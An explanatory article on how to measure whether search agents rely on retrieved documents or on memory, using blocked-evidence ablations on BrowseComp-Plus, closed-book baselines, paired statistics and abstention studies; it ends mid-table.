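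Deleting documents doesn't remove the model's memory, which can hold another copy of the answer. If the model can answer a question closed-book, deleting documents can't show whether they contributed. An experimenter has to ask questions the model can't answer from memory, such as questions about events after its training, or put a different answer in the documents and see whether the model gives that answer.

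### Necessary, depended on, or read

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that people often confuse when they remove evidence. They used long reports in which a fact may appear in a chart, in the paragraph beside it and again in a summary. They covered up passages instead of deleting documents from an index, but the distinctions apply equally to both methods.

A test of *region necessity* removes one location of the fact and checks whether the answer changes. For a search agent, the equivalent is deleting only the council page. If a local newspaper also named the architect, the answer may stay the same, and the council page would then be unnecessary. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a location can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. It would be a mistake to conclude that the answer did not depend on the documents, or to reject a valid citation because the cited location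 was unnecessary. In their tests, this mistake would have been common wherever a fact appeared more than once.

*Fact dependence* means that the answer changes when every instance of the fact is removed. An evidence-blocking ablation tests for this by deleting every document labeled as support, so it works only as far as the labels are complete. Since it also deletes the documents that lead to the answer, a drop in accuracy shows only that the answer depended on something in the deleted set. That might be the page that identified the building rather than the page that named the architect.

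*Source attribution* is the question of which instance the model read and whether its citation is faithful to that instance. Neither kind of removal can answer it. If the council page and the newspaper both name Ines Toller, the results of deleting either page or both don't depend on which page the agent used.

A search agent's log records which documents the search returned and which ones the agent opened. If the agent never retrieved the newspaper article, the name did not come from that article. But if both pages were in the context, or if the model also knew the name, the log cannot show which source the model used.

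### Correct guesses

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly without having memorized the answer. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* (2026), which introduces 2,250 questions about 800 PDF files, asked six models to guess the answers from the wording of the questions alone. The models got between 9.1% and 15.2% right, averaging 11.2%. The paper attributes about 3 points of the average to luck on yes-or-no and other two-option questions, and the remaining 8 to facts memorized from public documents. The 8-point figure may be somewhat high, since a model can also work out a plausible answer from hints in the question.

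BrowseComp questions mostly ask for a specific name, title or number, so blind luck should matter less. But a model can still make an informed guess. If the clues narrow the field to ten universities, a model that picks one at random will be right a tenth of the time. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore treats closed-book success as a sign of what a model's knowledge covers, not as proof of memorization.

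Guesses affect the two parts of the drop differently. A guess that is right in every condition correctly appears independent of retrieval, but it depends little on memory either. *LiveBrowseComp*'s closed-book prompt encourages guessing, which can raise *C* and so make search look less useful, and blocking more harmful, than they are. Asking for a confidence rating, or counting abstentions separately, would show how many of the correct closed-book answers a model gave with confidence.

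### Agents that do not search

Deleting documents cannot affect an agent's answer if the agent never searches. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, states the general rule for ablations: "A component that never executes cannot explain the result." Qwen3-32B, for example, did not use the search tool on some BrowseComp-Plus questions.

Suppose an agent searches on 40 of 100 questions and answers 20 fewer of them correctly when the evidence is blocked. Its accuracy drops 20 points overall, but 50 points on the questions where it searched. The overall drop describes the agent as it behaves in practice, while the 50-point drop describes how much its answers depend on the evidence when it searches. For agents with retrieval or memory systems, Jarmak similarly recommends making the main comparison on tasks where the system had a real chance to return something relevant, and reporting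 the result for the full set separately.

Deleting the supporting documents cannot affect whether an agent starts to search, because the agent has seen the same thing in both conditions before its first query, but it can affect how many searches follow. Restricting the comparison to questions on which the blocked agent searched ten times or more would therefore select the cases that blocking had made difficult.

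If the prompts differ, *C* and *B* can differ even for an agent that never searches. For such an agent, *F* and *B* should agree apart from random variation, and a positive *C* − *B* would reflect the difference in instructions. Counting tool calls before interpreting the scores helps avoid mistaking this gap for harm done by fruitless searching.

*F* − *B* can also be small because the agent searches poorly and rarely finds the evidence, even in the full index. Checking which evidence documents it retrieved with full access would show whether this happened.

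### Comparing the same questions

Questions differ enormously in difficulty, and this variation can swamp the effect of an intervention. Since all the conditions use the same questions, the experimenter can compare each question with itself. For *n* questions, the variance of the average difference between full-access and blocked scores is:

(*s*²<sub>F</sub> + *s*²<sub>B</sub> − 2 Cov(F, B)) / *n*

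Here *s*²<sub>F</sub> and *s*²<sub>B</sub> are the variances of the question scores in each condition, and the covariance measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. If the same questions tend to be easy in both conditions, the covariance is positive and the uncertainty shrinks. In that case, treating the two runs as independent samples leaves out the covariance and overstates the uncertainty.

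McNemar's test is the usual choice when each question has one right-or-wrong result in each condition. It uses only the questions whose result changed between conditions. Let *b* be the number that were right with full access and wrong when blocked, and *c* the number that were wrong with full access and right when blocked. If blocking made no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test compares (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

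Suppose two agents' accuracy on 200 questions falls from 60% to 54% when documents are blocked, a net loss of 12 correct answers each. If the first agent goes from right to wrong on 16 questions and from wrong to right on 4, McNemar's statistic is 7.2 and the p-value is about 0.007. If the second agent's counts are 56 and 44, the statistic is 1.44 and the p-value is about 0.23. The second agent's results changed on half of the questions, and its net loss could easily be chance.

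Repeated attempts need a different method because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Four attempts at each of 830 questions are therefore not 3,320 independent observations. A question-level bootstrap accounts for this. The experimenter draws 830 questions at random with replacement, takes all the attempts at each one from every condition, and recalculates the differences. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each difference forms its confidence interval. Yuan and colleagues used 2,000 such resamples to check how stable their rankings of systems were.

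Drawing whole questions also keeps each question's three scores together, which matters because *C* appears in both parts of the decomposition with opposite signs. If the closed-book run scores 3 points too high by chance, *F* − *C* shrinks by 3 points and *C* − *B* grows by 3, while *F* − *B* stays the same. Search then looks less helpful than it is, and blocking looks more damaging.

Pairing cannot correct for a difference in how the experimenter ran the conditions. Jarmak describes an experiment in which one group of runs received an altered version of the software project while the other received the original. Jarmak rejected the pairing because the tasks differed even though their names matched. Closed-book and blocked runs with different prompts have a milder form of this problem, because pairing them controls for the difficulty of the question but not for the effect of the instructions.

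Chance differences between runs can be as large as the effects that papers report. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at software tasks in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one of Jarmak's own comparisons, on five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035, and the task that had contributed most of it showed no difference. These figures come from coding agents, and search agents may vary more or less. A drop of 40 points is too large for noise of this size to explain, but a *C* − *B* of 3 or 4 points from single runs could be due to chance.

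Resampling questions also doesn't account for changes that affect a whole run, such as a provider updating the model between conditions. Fixing the model version, or running the conditions over the same period, reduces that risk.

### How pass@4 changes the picture

When an agent's output is random, a document can make an answer more likely without guaranteeing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis extended the definition of causal dependence to cover such cases, so that an event depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without the cause. For a search agent, this means comparing the probability of a correct answer with and without the documents. One run in each condition gives only a very rough estimate of these probabilities.

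Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, used a similar test to choose training examples for a small search model. They kept an example with two searches only if the larger model that had produced it failed when limited to one search. This is a sensible way to exclude needless second searches, but if the limited run fails by chance, the example is kept even though one search would usually have been enough.

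Running each question four times gives better estimates, provided that the scoring preserves them. Pass@4 keeps only whether at least one attempt succeeded. Assuming independent attempts, the table shows what happens to two questions when blocking lowers the chance of success:

| Chance per attempt, full access to blocked | Fall in average accuracy | Fall in pass@4 | Fall in share with all four correct |
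|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 40 points | 6 points | 59 points |
| 20% to 5% | 15 points | 40 points | 0.2 points |

On the first question, the agent goes from nearly always right to right half the time. A user who asks once would notice this drop, but pass@4 barely changes because the agent is still very likely to succeed at least once in four attempts. On the second question, pass@4 exaggerates the change because four attempts turn an unlikely success into a fairly likely one. The share of questions with all four attempts correct has the opposite bias and mainly reflects changes on easy questions.

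The decomposition works with any of these measures, but the sizes of its parts depend on the measure, so all three scores must use the same one. Pass@4 also raises the score a model can get by guessing. A model that picks at random among ten candidates is right on 10% of single attempts, but it scores 34% by pass@4 if its guesses are independent. With two candidates, its pass@4 score is 94%.

*LiveBrowseComp* reports both its closed-book and its blocked scores as pass@4. Average accuracy can never exceed pass@4, so a very low blocked score means that the agent was rarely right on any attempt. A high closed-book score is harder to interpret, because it includes questions that the model got right only once in four tries. If an agent fails on such a question under blocked search, the model may not have produced the remembered answer that time, rather than having abandoned it.

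## The blocked-search experiment on BrowseComp-Plus

*LiveBrowseComp* appeared in May 2026. Before building a new benchmark, researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu ran a pilot study. They tested models closed-book, blocked the evidence, and traced where the agents' search queries came from.

### The setup

The closed-book tests covered BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, HLE (expert-level questions), and GAIA (general tasks for assistants with tools). Across six models and the four benchmarks, pass@4 without tools averaged 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 scored highest, with 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH. On HLE, tools added only 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6.

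For the blocking experiment, the researchers built a dense index of the BrowseComp-Plus library with Qwen3-8B-Embedding, an open embedding model. They left out every evidence and gold document, so only hard negatives and unrelated documents remained.

All six models ran in the same scaffold, which passes a model's queries to the search tool and returns the results. The scaffold came from REDSearcher, an earlier search-agent project. The models have open weights and come from four Chinese developers. The paper also evaluates closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its new benchmark, but gives no blocked scores for them.

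### The scores

These are the pass@4 scores in percent, with the loss in points and as a share of the closed-book score:

| Model | Parameters | Closed-book | Blocked search | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 744 billion | 21.3 | 7.4 | 13.9 | 65% |
| GLM 5.1 | 754 billion | 23.3 | 9.4 | 13.9 | 60% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 44.5 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 82% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 19.7 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 86% |
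| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | 25.5 | 2.3 | 23.2 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 22.5 | 7.0 | 15.5 | 69% |
| Average | | 26.1 | 6.2 | 19.9 | 76% |

Every model did worse with a search tool and the supporting documents removed than with no tool at all. MiniMax M2.5 accounts for much of the average loss, but the average for the other five still falls from 22.5% to 5.8%.

*LiveBrowseComp* notes that the largest drops occur in models with substantial closed-book scores. That is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 20% cannot lose 36 points. But Kimi-K2.5, which had the lowest closed-book score of the six models, lost the second-largest share of that score, while the two GLM models kept the largest shares of theirs. How much a model knows therefore doesn't explain how much of its score it keeps. The Kimi models also ran with their own system prompt, so the difference may not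 come from the models themselves.

If both columns cover the same questions, the scores also set a minimum on how many answers each model lost. Kimi-K2.6 answered 25.5% of the questions correctly at least once closed-book, but only 2.3% under blocked search. So on at least 23.2% of the questions, it got the right answer without tools but failed in all four blocked attempts. The true figure is higher if some of its blocked successes were on questions it missed closed-book.

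The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the losses. For GLM 5.0, which ties for the smallest loss at 13.9 points, the 95% margin would be about ±3.3 points if the experiment used all 830 questions and about ±9.5 points if it used only 100. The blocked scores of the GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models are too close to rank confidently. The two Kimi models scored lower, and with 830 questions, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

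### Which questions the closed-book column covers

The paper also never clearly states which questions the closed-book column covers. The abstract gives MiniMax's 44.5% as a BrowseComp score, but a later passage gives closed-book scores of 20% to 44% for BrowseComp-Plus. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, a news report on the study, labels the chart in that later passage as BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 22.5% in the table above and 20.4% elsewhere in the paper, so the two scores may come from different question sets or separate runs. But MiniMax scores 44.5% in both places.

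If the closed-book scores come from all 1,266 BrowseComp questions and the blocked scores from only the 830 that BrowseComp-Plus kept, the mismatch could change the size of the losses but is very unlikely to change their direction. MiniMax would have answered about 563 questions correctly closed-book. Even if those included all 436 omitted questions, the other 127 would give it 15% on the 830, still well above 8.0%. The other models' losses would disappear only if those models had correctly answered between 48% and 70% of the omitted questions but fewer than 10% of the rest. That is very unlikely, since BrowseComp-Plus mostly dropped questions because the evidence for them could not be assembled.

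### Where the queries came from

To explain the low blocked scores, the researchers examined search logs from BrowseComp-Plus and identified where each query's key information first appeared. They called a query model-originated if the information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. For example, a search for "Ines Toller Harrowmere library" is model-originated if the agent came up with Toller's name itself, and retrieval-originated if it had read the name in a search result.

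More than half of each model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. According to The Decoder, the paper's chart shows the share rising to between 70% and 80%. The researchers conclude that agents mostly keep basing their searches on their own hypotheses instead of following leads in the documents.

This classification is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't explain who or what sorted the queries, how reliable the sorting was, or how it treated information from the question itself, which an agent's first query has to use. And a name may appear first in the model's reasoning because the model inferred it from a page it had just read.

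A model-originated query does not have to contain the right answer either. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* describes two cases from runs of six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the evidence in place. On one question, which required identifying the author of a 2020 article, Kimi K2.6 kept guessing what the clues referred to, trying the game Animal Crossing and the life skill "patience", and made 90 searches without finding the author. On another, about a US state's bird, it tested candidate capitals such as Austin, Olympia and Sacramento against the clues and correctly arrived at Idaho's Mountain Bluebird.

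The agent seems to have supplied the candidates itself in both cases, so many of these queries would presumably count as model-originated. But in the first case it had no correct candidate to confirm. In the second, it used the documents to decide between candidates, which looks more like discovery than confirmation, even though the search started from the model's prior knowledge.

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that agents often just rephrase a query after a failed search, but gives no figure for this. The *Diagnosing* study measured how many words consecutive queries shared. For GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at most 0.8% of pairs of consecutive queries were near-identical, and about half or more had little overlap. The *LiveBrowseComp* claim could still be true, because word overlap misses a paraphrase in entirely new words and agents may repeat themselves more when the evidence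 is missing, but it needs to be measured.

### Whether agents used the evidence they found

The researchers also measured how often agents used evidence that supported the answer after a search returned it. They counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1. These figures must come from runs with the supporting documents available, and DeepSeek v3.2 is not among the six models in the blocking experiment.

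The rate is below one third, but it is measured per retrieval rather than per question. The same page can come back in many searches, and an agent that has already noted the architect's name has no reason to mention it again. In the *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* runs, between 58% and 74% of the search steps after the first gold document added no new evidence. An agent could therefore ignore most of the supporting documents it retrieves and still base its answer on one of them.

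That study also found 366 questions for which some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with only 2.2% for those that didn't. This gap strongly suggests that the first group used the evidence.

The 2.2% is only weak support for the low blocked scores, because it comes mostly from agents that did not know the answer to begin with. Like the agents in the blocked runs, they had a working search tool and no gold document. But an agent that recalls the answer can search for it by name and will then usually find a gold document, which excludes it from this group. The study treats the 2.2% as a limit on how often agents answer from memory, but acknowledges that it cannot separate search skill from searches informed by prior knowledge. Deleting the documents avoids this problem, because even an agent that knows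 the answer can't find them.

### Intrinsic knowledge dependence

The researchers call the pattern they found intrinsic knowledge dependence (IKD), meaning that agents generate hypotheses from their parametric memory and use retrieval mainly to confirm them.

To support this claim, the researchers first point to the closed-book scores, which show that models can answer many of the questions before they search. The blocked scores show that searching becomes harmful when it can't confirm those answers. The researchers use the logs to explain why: agents search from their own guesses, don't reliably fall back on a remembered answer or switch to a retrieved alternative when they find no support, and often fail to use support when they do find it. They infer that fixed benchmarks reward knowing what to search for, and they built their new benchmark from recent facts to remove that advantage.

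The name can be misleading. After the documents were deleted, agents failed most of the questions they could answer closed-book, whereas agents that simply trusted their memories would have still answered nearly all of them. The results fit an agent that thinks of an answer but commits to it only after finding support, like the confirmer in the Harrowmere example, so its correct answers depend on both memory and the documents.

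Low blocked scores are equally consistent with an agent working through the clues one search at a time and never thinking of the answer it would have given closed-book. The logs could help distinguish this from an agent thinking of the answer and abandoning it. If "Ines Toller" appears in the agent's reasoning during a blocked run but not in its final answer, the agent abandoned the name; if the name never appears, the agent didn't think of it. *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't report how often either happened.

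It also doesn't report abstentions, so we can't tell whether Kimi-K2.6, at 2.3%, mostly refused to answer or mostly invented answers. The difference matters because the paper claims that a robust agent should "preserve a plausible answer when search fails to find support". That would suit someone competing in a quiz, but someone who asked for a sourced answer might prefer a refusal, or at least a warning that the answer comes from memory.

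Agents answer a cluster of BrowseComp questions within a few turns, which is further evidence for IKD. The researchers infer that the agents already suspected the answer and only needed to check it. But a few searches can also be enough to find the evidence. In the *Diagnosing* runs, GLM 5.1 had retrieved a gold document within its first five searches on 51.9% of questions. Its prior knowledge may have helped it choose those searches, so the two explanations overlap.

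The source of the closed-book knowledge is also uncertain. The researchers emphasize broad knowledge, but MiniMax M2.5, the smallest of the six models, scores about twice as high closed-book as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has seven times as many parameters. DeepSeek's disabled reasoning may explain some of the difference. So could exposure to BrowseComp questions in training, which the researchers don't test for. Broad knowledge and exposure to the questions would both count as parametric memory in the blocking experiment, but only broad knowledge would support the claim that benchmarks get easier as models learn more about the world.

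### Splitting the drop for MiniMax M2.5

MiniMax scored 73.0% with search, 44.5% closed-book and 8.0% under blocked search, so *F* − *B* = (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *B*) becomes:

65.0 = 28.5 + 36.5

On these figures, more than half of the drop consists of answers that the model could have given without searching.

The calculation is only illustrative, because the 73.0% comes from the live web and *LiveBrowseComp* gives no full-access score on BrowseComp-Plus to compare with the blocked one. Search would have added 15.5 points if MiniMax's full-access score there were 60%, and 40.5 points if it were 85%. The 36.5 points are more reliable because they don't depend on the full-access score.

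For three of the other models, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* supplies full-access scores on BrowseComp-Plus, using an embedding model from the same Qwen3 family. The table combines them with the closed-book and blocked scores from *LiveBrowseComp*:

| Model | Full access (*F*) | Closed-book (*C*) | Blocked (*B*) | *F* − *B* | *F* − *C* | *C* − *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
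| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 64.7 | 50.8 | 13.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 69.2 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 66.9 | 43.7 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.6 | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.6 | 46.1 | 15.5 |

These figures also come from different experiments. The *Diagnosing* agents had one attempt per question instead of four, at most 128 turns instead of 250, and a different judge. Giving them four attempts could only raise *F*, so the difference in attempts makes *F* − *C* look smaller than it would if both experiments allowed the same number. The other differences could make it look larger or smaller.

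Even so, the net gain of search accounts for 65% to 79% of each drop, the reverse of MiniMax's pattern. For these three models, the documents seem to supply many answers that the models couldn't produce by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents use search mainly to confirm answers, at least as an account of where their correct answers come from.

### Later experiments and newer models

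No direct replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later work is *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors*, from November, which also uses BrowseComp-Plus and does separate abstentions from wrong answers. In one condition, four open models received passages that were probably on topic but did not contain the correct answer. The models had no search tool. Each model was also tested only on questions it had answered wrongly closed-book, so the study can't show whether models abandon correct answers.

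It does show how differently models react to unhelpful text. Averaged over prompts with and without a suggested wrong answer, Gemma-4-31B abstained 57.8% of the time, Qwen3.5-35B 41.8%, gpt-oss-120b 31.9% and Nemotron-3-Nano 0.6%. Without a suggestion, Gemma abstained on 383 of its roughly 540 questions, although it had answered all of them closed-book. If the models in the blocking experiment vary this much, similar blocked scores could reflect different behavior.

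An agent can score well above a few percent even when the evidence is missing. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) examined 9,000 questions used to train search agents and found 3,321 whose evidence the agents could not retrieve from the standard copy of Wikipedia. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, and 831 correctly on every attempt. The model was in training, so rewards for correct answers may have taught it some of the answers, and the questions were probably easier to answer from memory than those in BrowseComp. The low scores in *LiveBrowseComp* therefore apply to the models and questions tested there, and other agents may answer far more questions correctly without the evidence.

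Newer models can lose more accuracy when search is blocked. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions to a general collection of 553 million documents, leaving 37 of the questions unchanged. In single runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5% closed-book and 85.0% with search, while the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B scored 5.0% and 16.3%.

It is unknown how much of its 52.5% GPT-6.1 Sol would keep under blocked search. Testing this on this collection would require deleting far more documents than on BrowseComp-Plus. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues labeled an average of 143 relevant documents per question, including duplicates, compared with 6.1 evidence documents in the original library.

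## Why a blocked search tool can be worse than no tool

In the blocked-search experiment, agents failed to correctly answer most of the questions that the same models had answered correctly closed-book. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a fault, assuming that a sound agent would ignore unhelpful results and keep its remembered answer. But the agents may have had good reason to doubt their answers. They may also have picked up wrong answers from misleading pages, followed more cautious instructions than the closed-book models, or run out of steps before answering. Several of these could happen in the same run.

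### Should the agent keep its answer?

Suppose an agent recalls that Ines Toller designed the Harrowmere library and gives this a probability of 0.6. It then searches for support. It expects to find some 80% of the time if the name is right and 10% of the time if the name is wrong, since a careless page might link Toller to the building anyway. The search finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the name is right is now:

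(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25

The returned pages may have been unrelated to Toller, but the failure to find a better page is still evidence against the name, and an agent that kept its confidence at 0.6 would be ignoring that evidence.

How much a failed search should lower the agent's confidence depends on how well the agent searches. If it finds support for only 30% of correct answers, the same failure lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.54. Further failed searches should lower it less than the first, because they tend to share a cause. If the index lacks the council page, for example, rewording the query won't find it.

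A search of a blocked index cannot find the supporting documents, even when the agent's answer is right. An agent that knew this would have no reason to doubt its answer after a failed search and should behave as *LiveBrowseComp* recommends. But nobody told the agents about the deletion, so they had no reason to think this index was worse than any other.

Whether an agent should still answer with a 0.25 chance of being right depends on how bad a mistake is. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. Answering is then worth 0.25 − 0.75*c* on average, which is positive only if *c* is below one third. Before the search, when the chance was 0.6, the limit was 1.5. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good (*c* = 1), the agent should therefore answer before the search and abstain after it. BrowseComp scoring sets *c* to zero, so a guess always beats an abstention.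 The agent's default prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't mention the scoring, so an agent could lose many points by abstaining even if it reasoned well.

Switching to another name is harder to justify, because Toller may still be the most likely architect at a probability of 0.25. If ten other architects share the remaining 0.75 equally, each has a probability of 0.075.

The exception is when another answer was already a strong rival. If the agent had given one other architect a probability of 0.2 at the start, the failed search for Toller would raise it to 0.375, enough to overtake Toller. But the agent should then check the rival in the same way. If that search also fails, and the same rates apply independently, Toller leads again, with 0.35 to the rival's 0.12. So reasonable doubt could explain why blocked agents abstain, but it can't explain why they confidently give a different answer,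 unless something they read supported that answer.

### Abstaining after unhelpful passages

For *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors*, Pagadala and colleagues tested how four open models react to unhelpful passages without a search tool. They used only the questions that each model had got wrong closed-book, which left between 285 and 542 per model and 709 different questions in all. They then asked these questions again with four kinds of evidence:

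- **None:** no passages.
- **Neutral:** passages that rank highly for the question but come from documents not labeled as evidence, and that contain neither the correct answer nor the model's earlier wrong one.
- **Partial:** passages from evidence documents that don't state the answer, padded with neutral text.
- **Complete:** passages from all the evidence documents, including one that states the answer.

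In most tests, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, either as its own tentative or confident statement or as a claim by an insistent user. With every combination of evidence and wording, the experiment came to 26,665 tests. These are the abstention rates in percent:

| Model | None | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 1.3 |
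| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.0 | 41.8 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0 | 31.9 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Gemma and Qwen3.5 abstained far more often when they had neutral passages. Every condition used the same system prompt, which allowed the model to say that it could not determine the answer, so the instructions can't explain the difference. The neutral column includes tests without an earlier answer in the conversation and the first column doesn't, so the two are not fully comparable. Without those tests, Gemma's neutral rate falls to about 53%, still six times its rate without passages.

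The prompt described the passages as search results, so Gemma and Qwen3.5 may have treated the passages as evidence that a search had failed. That would fit the Bayesian account. But gpt-oss hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never abstained, so not all models respond this way.

The tests with a tentative earlier answer come closest to a blocked search, because the model starts with an answer and finds no support for it. Gemma repeated its earlier answer 78.2% of the time without passages, but only 30.9% of the time with neutral passages. The rate fell from 63.2% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5, from 90.2% to 64.0% for Nemotron and from 51.9% to 41.3% for gpt-oss. When Gemma and Qwen3.5 dropped the answer, they mostly abstained. Nemotron nearly always gave a different answer, although failing to find support for one answer doesn't justify switching to another.

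All of these earlier answers were wrong. Models are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they may give up a correct answer less readily than they gave up these.

Search can also make models less cautious. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable (for example, who won the 2030 World Cup). Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Models abstained more when the retrieved text contained evidence that the question had no answer. Most text contains no such evidence, and a page of related facts can make a question look answerable.

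### Misleading pages

*LiveBrowseComp* suggests that blocked searches draw agents away from correct answers and toward the hard negatives. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues found those documents by searching for separate parts of each question, so a typical one fits one or two clues. An agent looking for the architect of a library that became a brewery might find the architect of a different brewery and stop there.

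Pages that almost answer a question seem especially likely to lead models to wrong answers. *CLADE* (2026), a study of questions from a biomedical database, compared pages that give only the general category of an answer with pages that give nothing relevant. The category pages led to more wrong answers in every model it tested with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the two sets of questions also differed before any pages were shown. Qwen2.5-7B, answering closed-book, declined 32.1% of the questions paired with category pages and 59.4% of those paired with irrelevant pages. *CLADE* corrects for this by measuring how each page changes the closed-book result, and blocking experiments could do the same for each question.

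Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy when there is no search. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a 60-task graduate economics exam. Adding one irrelevant passage to a task lowered the chance of a correct answer from 62.2% to 49.1%. However, a model might reasonably treat everything in an exam question as relevant, which would not be reasonable for search results.

Models can ignore text that is obviously useless. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of automatically generated factual questions, includes some with false premises. Models that recognized the false premise closed-book were more likely to point it out when the search had returned irrelevant documents than when it had returned the right ones. *IRB* attributes this to the models discarding the irrelevant documents and relying on their own knowledge, whereas relevant documents encouraged them to attempt an answer. If so,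 random pages should harm agents less than hard negatives do.

Replacing the search results with a message, as Chandradevan and colleagues did, tests this more directly. If the remaining passages had been leading agents away from answers they remembered, agents should have given more of those answers once the passages were removed. On Natural Questions, Claude Opus 5.5's correct answers rose from 41.6% to 46.3%, and its wrong answers fell from 52.9% to 46.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained less than two points. Neither model gained more than two points on HotpotQA.

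These models therefore lost only a few correct answers because of misleading passages. The test is less useful for the Qwen models, because the message itself made them abstain. The hard negatives in BrowseComp-Plus may also be more misleading than ordinary Wikipedia passages, and the models in the blocked-search experiment may be easier to mislead than Claude.

### Different instructions

The closed-book and blocked conditions in *LiveBrowseComp* also differed in what they told the model to do:

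| | Closed-book | Blocked search, default prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Expert who answers from its own knowledge | Researcher who cross-checks many sources |
| When to answer | Once a candidate fits most of the clues | Once it has collected enough information |
| When unsure | Make the "best educated guess" | Note uncertainty where sources disagree, and "avoid unsupported speculation" |
| If it runs too long | For GLM and Kimi, the software cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer | A message asks for a final answer based on the information gathered |

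The closed-book prompt makes it hard to abstain. An agent following the search prompt might reasonably treat a name it remembers but can't find in any source as "unsupported speculation". But that phrase appears in an instruction about staying neutral and presenting competing views fairly, so a model might not apply it to an uncertain final answer. The Kimi models also used their own prompt, so the default wording can't explain why they lost the largest shares of their closed-book scores.

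The procedures for runs that go on too long may matter as much as the prompts. When GLM or Kimi reasoned past its limit closed-book, the software inserted the unfinished reasoning into the model's own reply and marked it as complete. For GLM, the software also opened the answer field, which made it hard for the model not to answer. It did the same for Kimi if Kimi still failed to answer. A search agent that reached its limit only received a message pointing it to the information it had gathered, so an agent that had found nothing useful could say so.

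Differences in reasoning settings may have had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result. Its closed-book score might have been higher with extended reasoning switched on, which would make its true loss from blocked search larger than the reported 15.5 points.

Chandradevan and colleagues kept the blocked index and search tool the same but added a line to the system prompt telling agents to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results did not support an answer. On Natural Questions, Opus 5.5's correct answers fell by almost half, from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. The automatic scoring counts some correct answers as wrong, so the wrong-answer rates are probably too high. Correct answers fell less for other models, from 35.0% to 31.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 14.8% to 9.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

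The *LiveBrowseComp* prompt is much milder, and a milder difference between prompts may have little effect on most models. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) asked ten models questions about Mexican regulations without giving them evidence. One prompt allowed them to abstain and the other required an answer. Eight models' scores did not differ significantly between the two prompts. When required to answer, Qwen3.8-27B scored 12.5 points higher and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.7 points higher. The reported p-values suggest that results changed on only six or seven questions for each of these two models, so the test could easily have missed smaller effects in the others.

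The average loss in *LiveBrowseComp* was 19.9 points. Judging by these results, the instructions could explain a substantial part of the loss in some of the six models, but probably not all of it in every model.

### Runs that end without an answer

A search agent can also fail by never stopping. *DeepStress* replaced the search tool with a generator that wrote a new document for each query. In one condition, every document was about an unrelated question. Agents could make up to 100 tool calls on each of 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus. The paper also reports closed-book scores, so we can compare useless search with no search. The table gives percentages for two OpenAI models at three levels of reasoning effort, with the closed-book scores averaged over the two question sets:

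| Model and effort | Correct, closed-book | Correct, irrelevant results | Ran out of tool calls | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, low | 26.8 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
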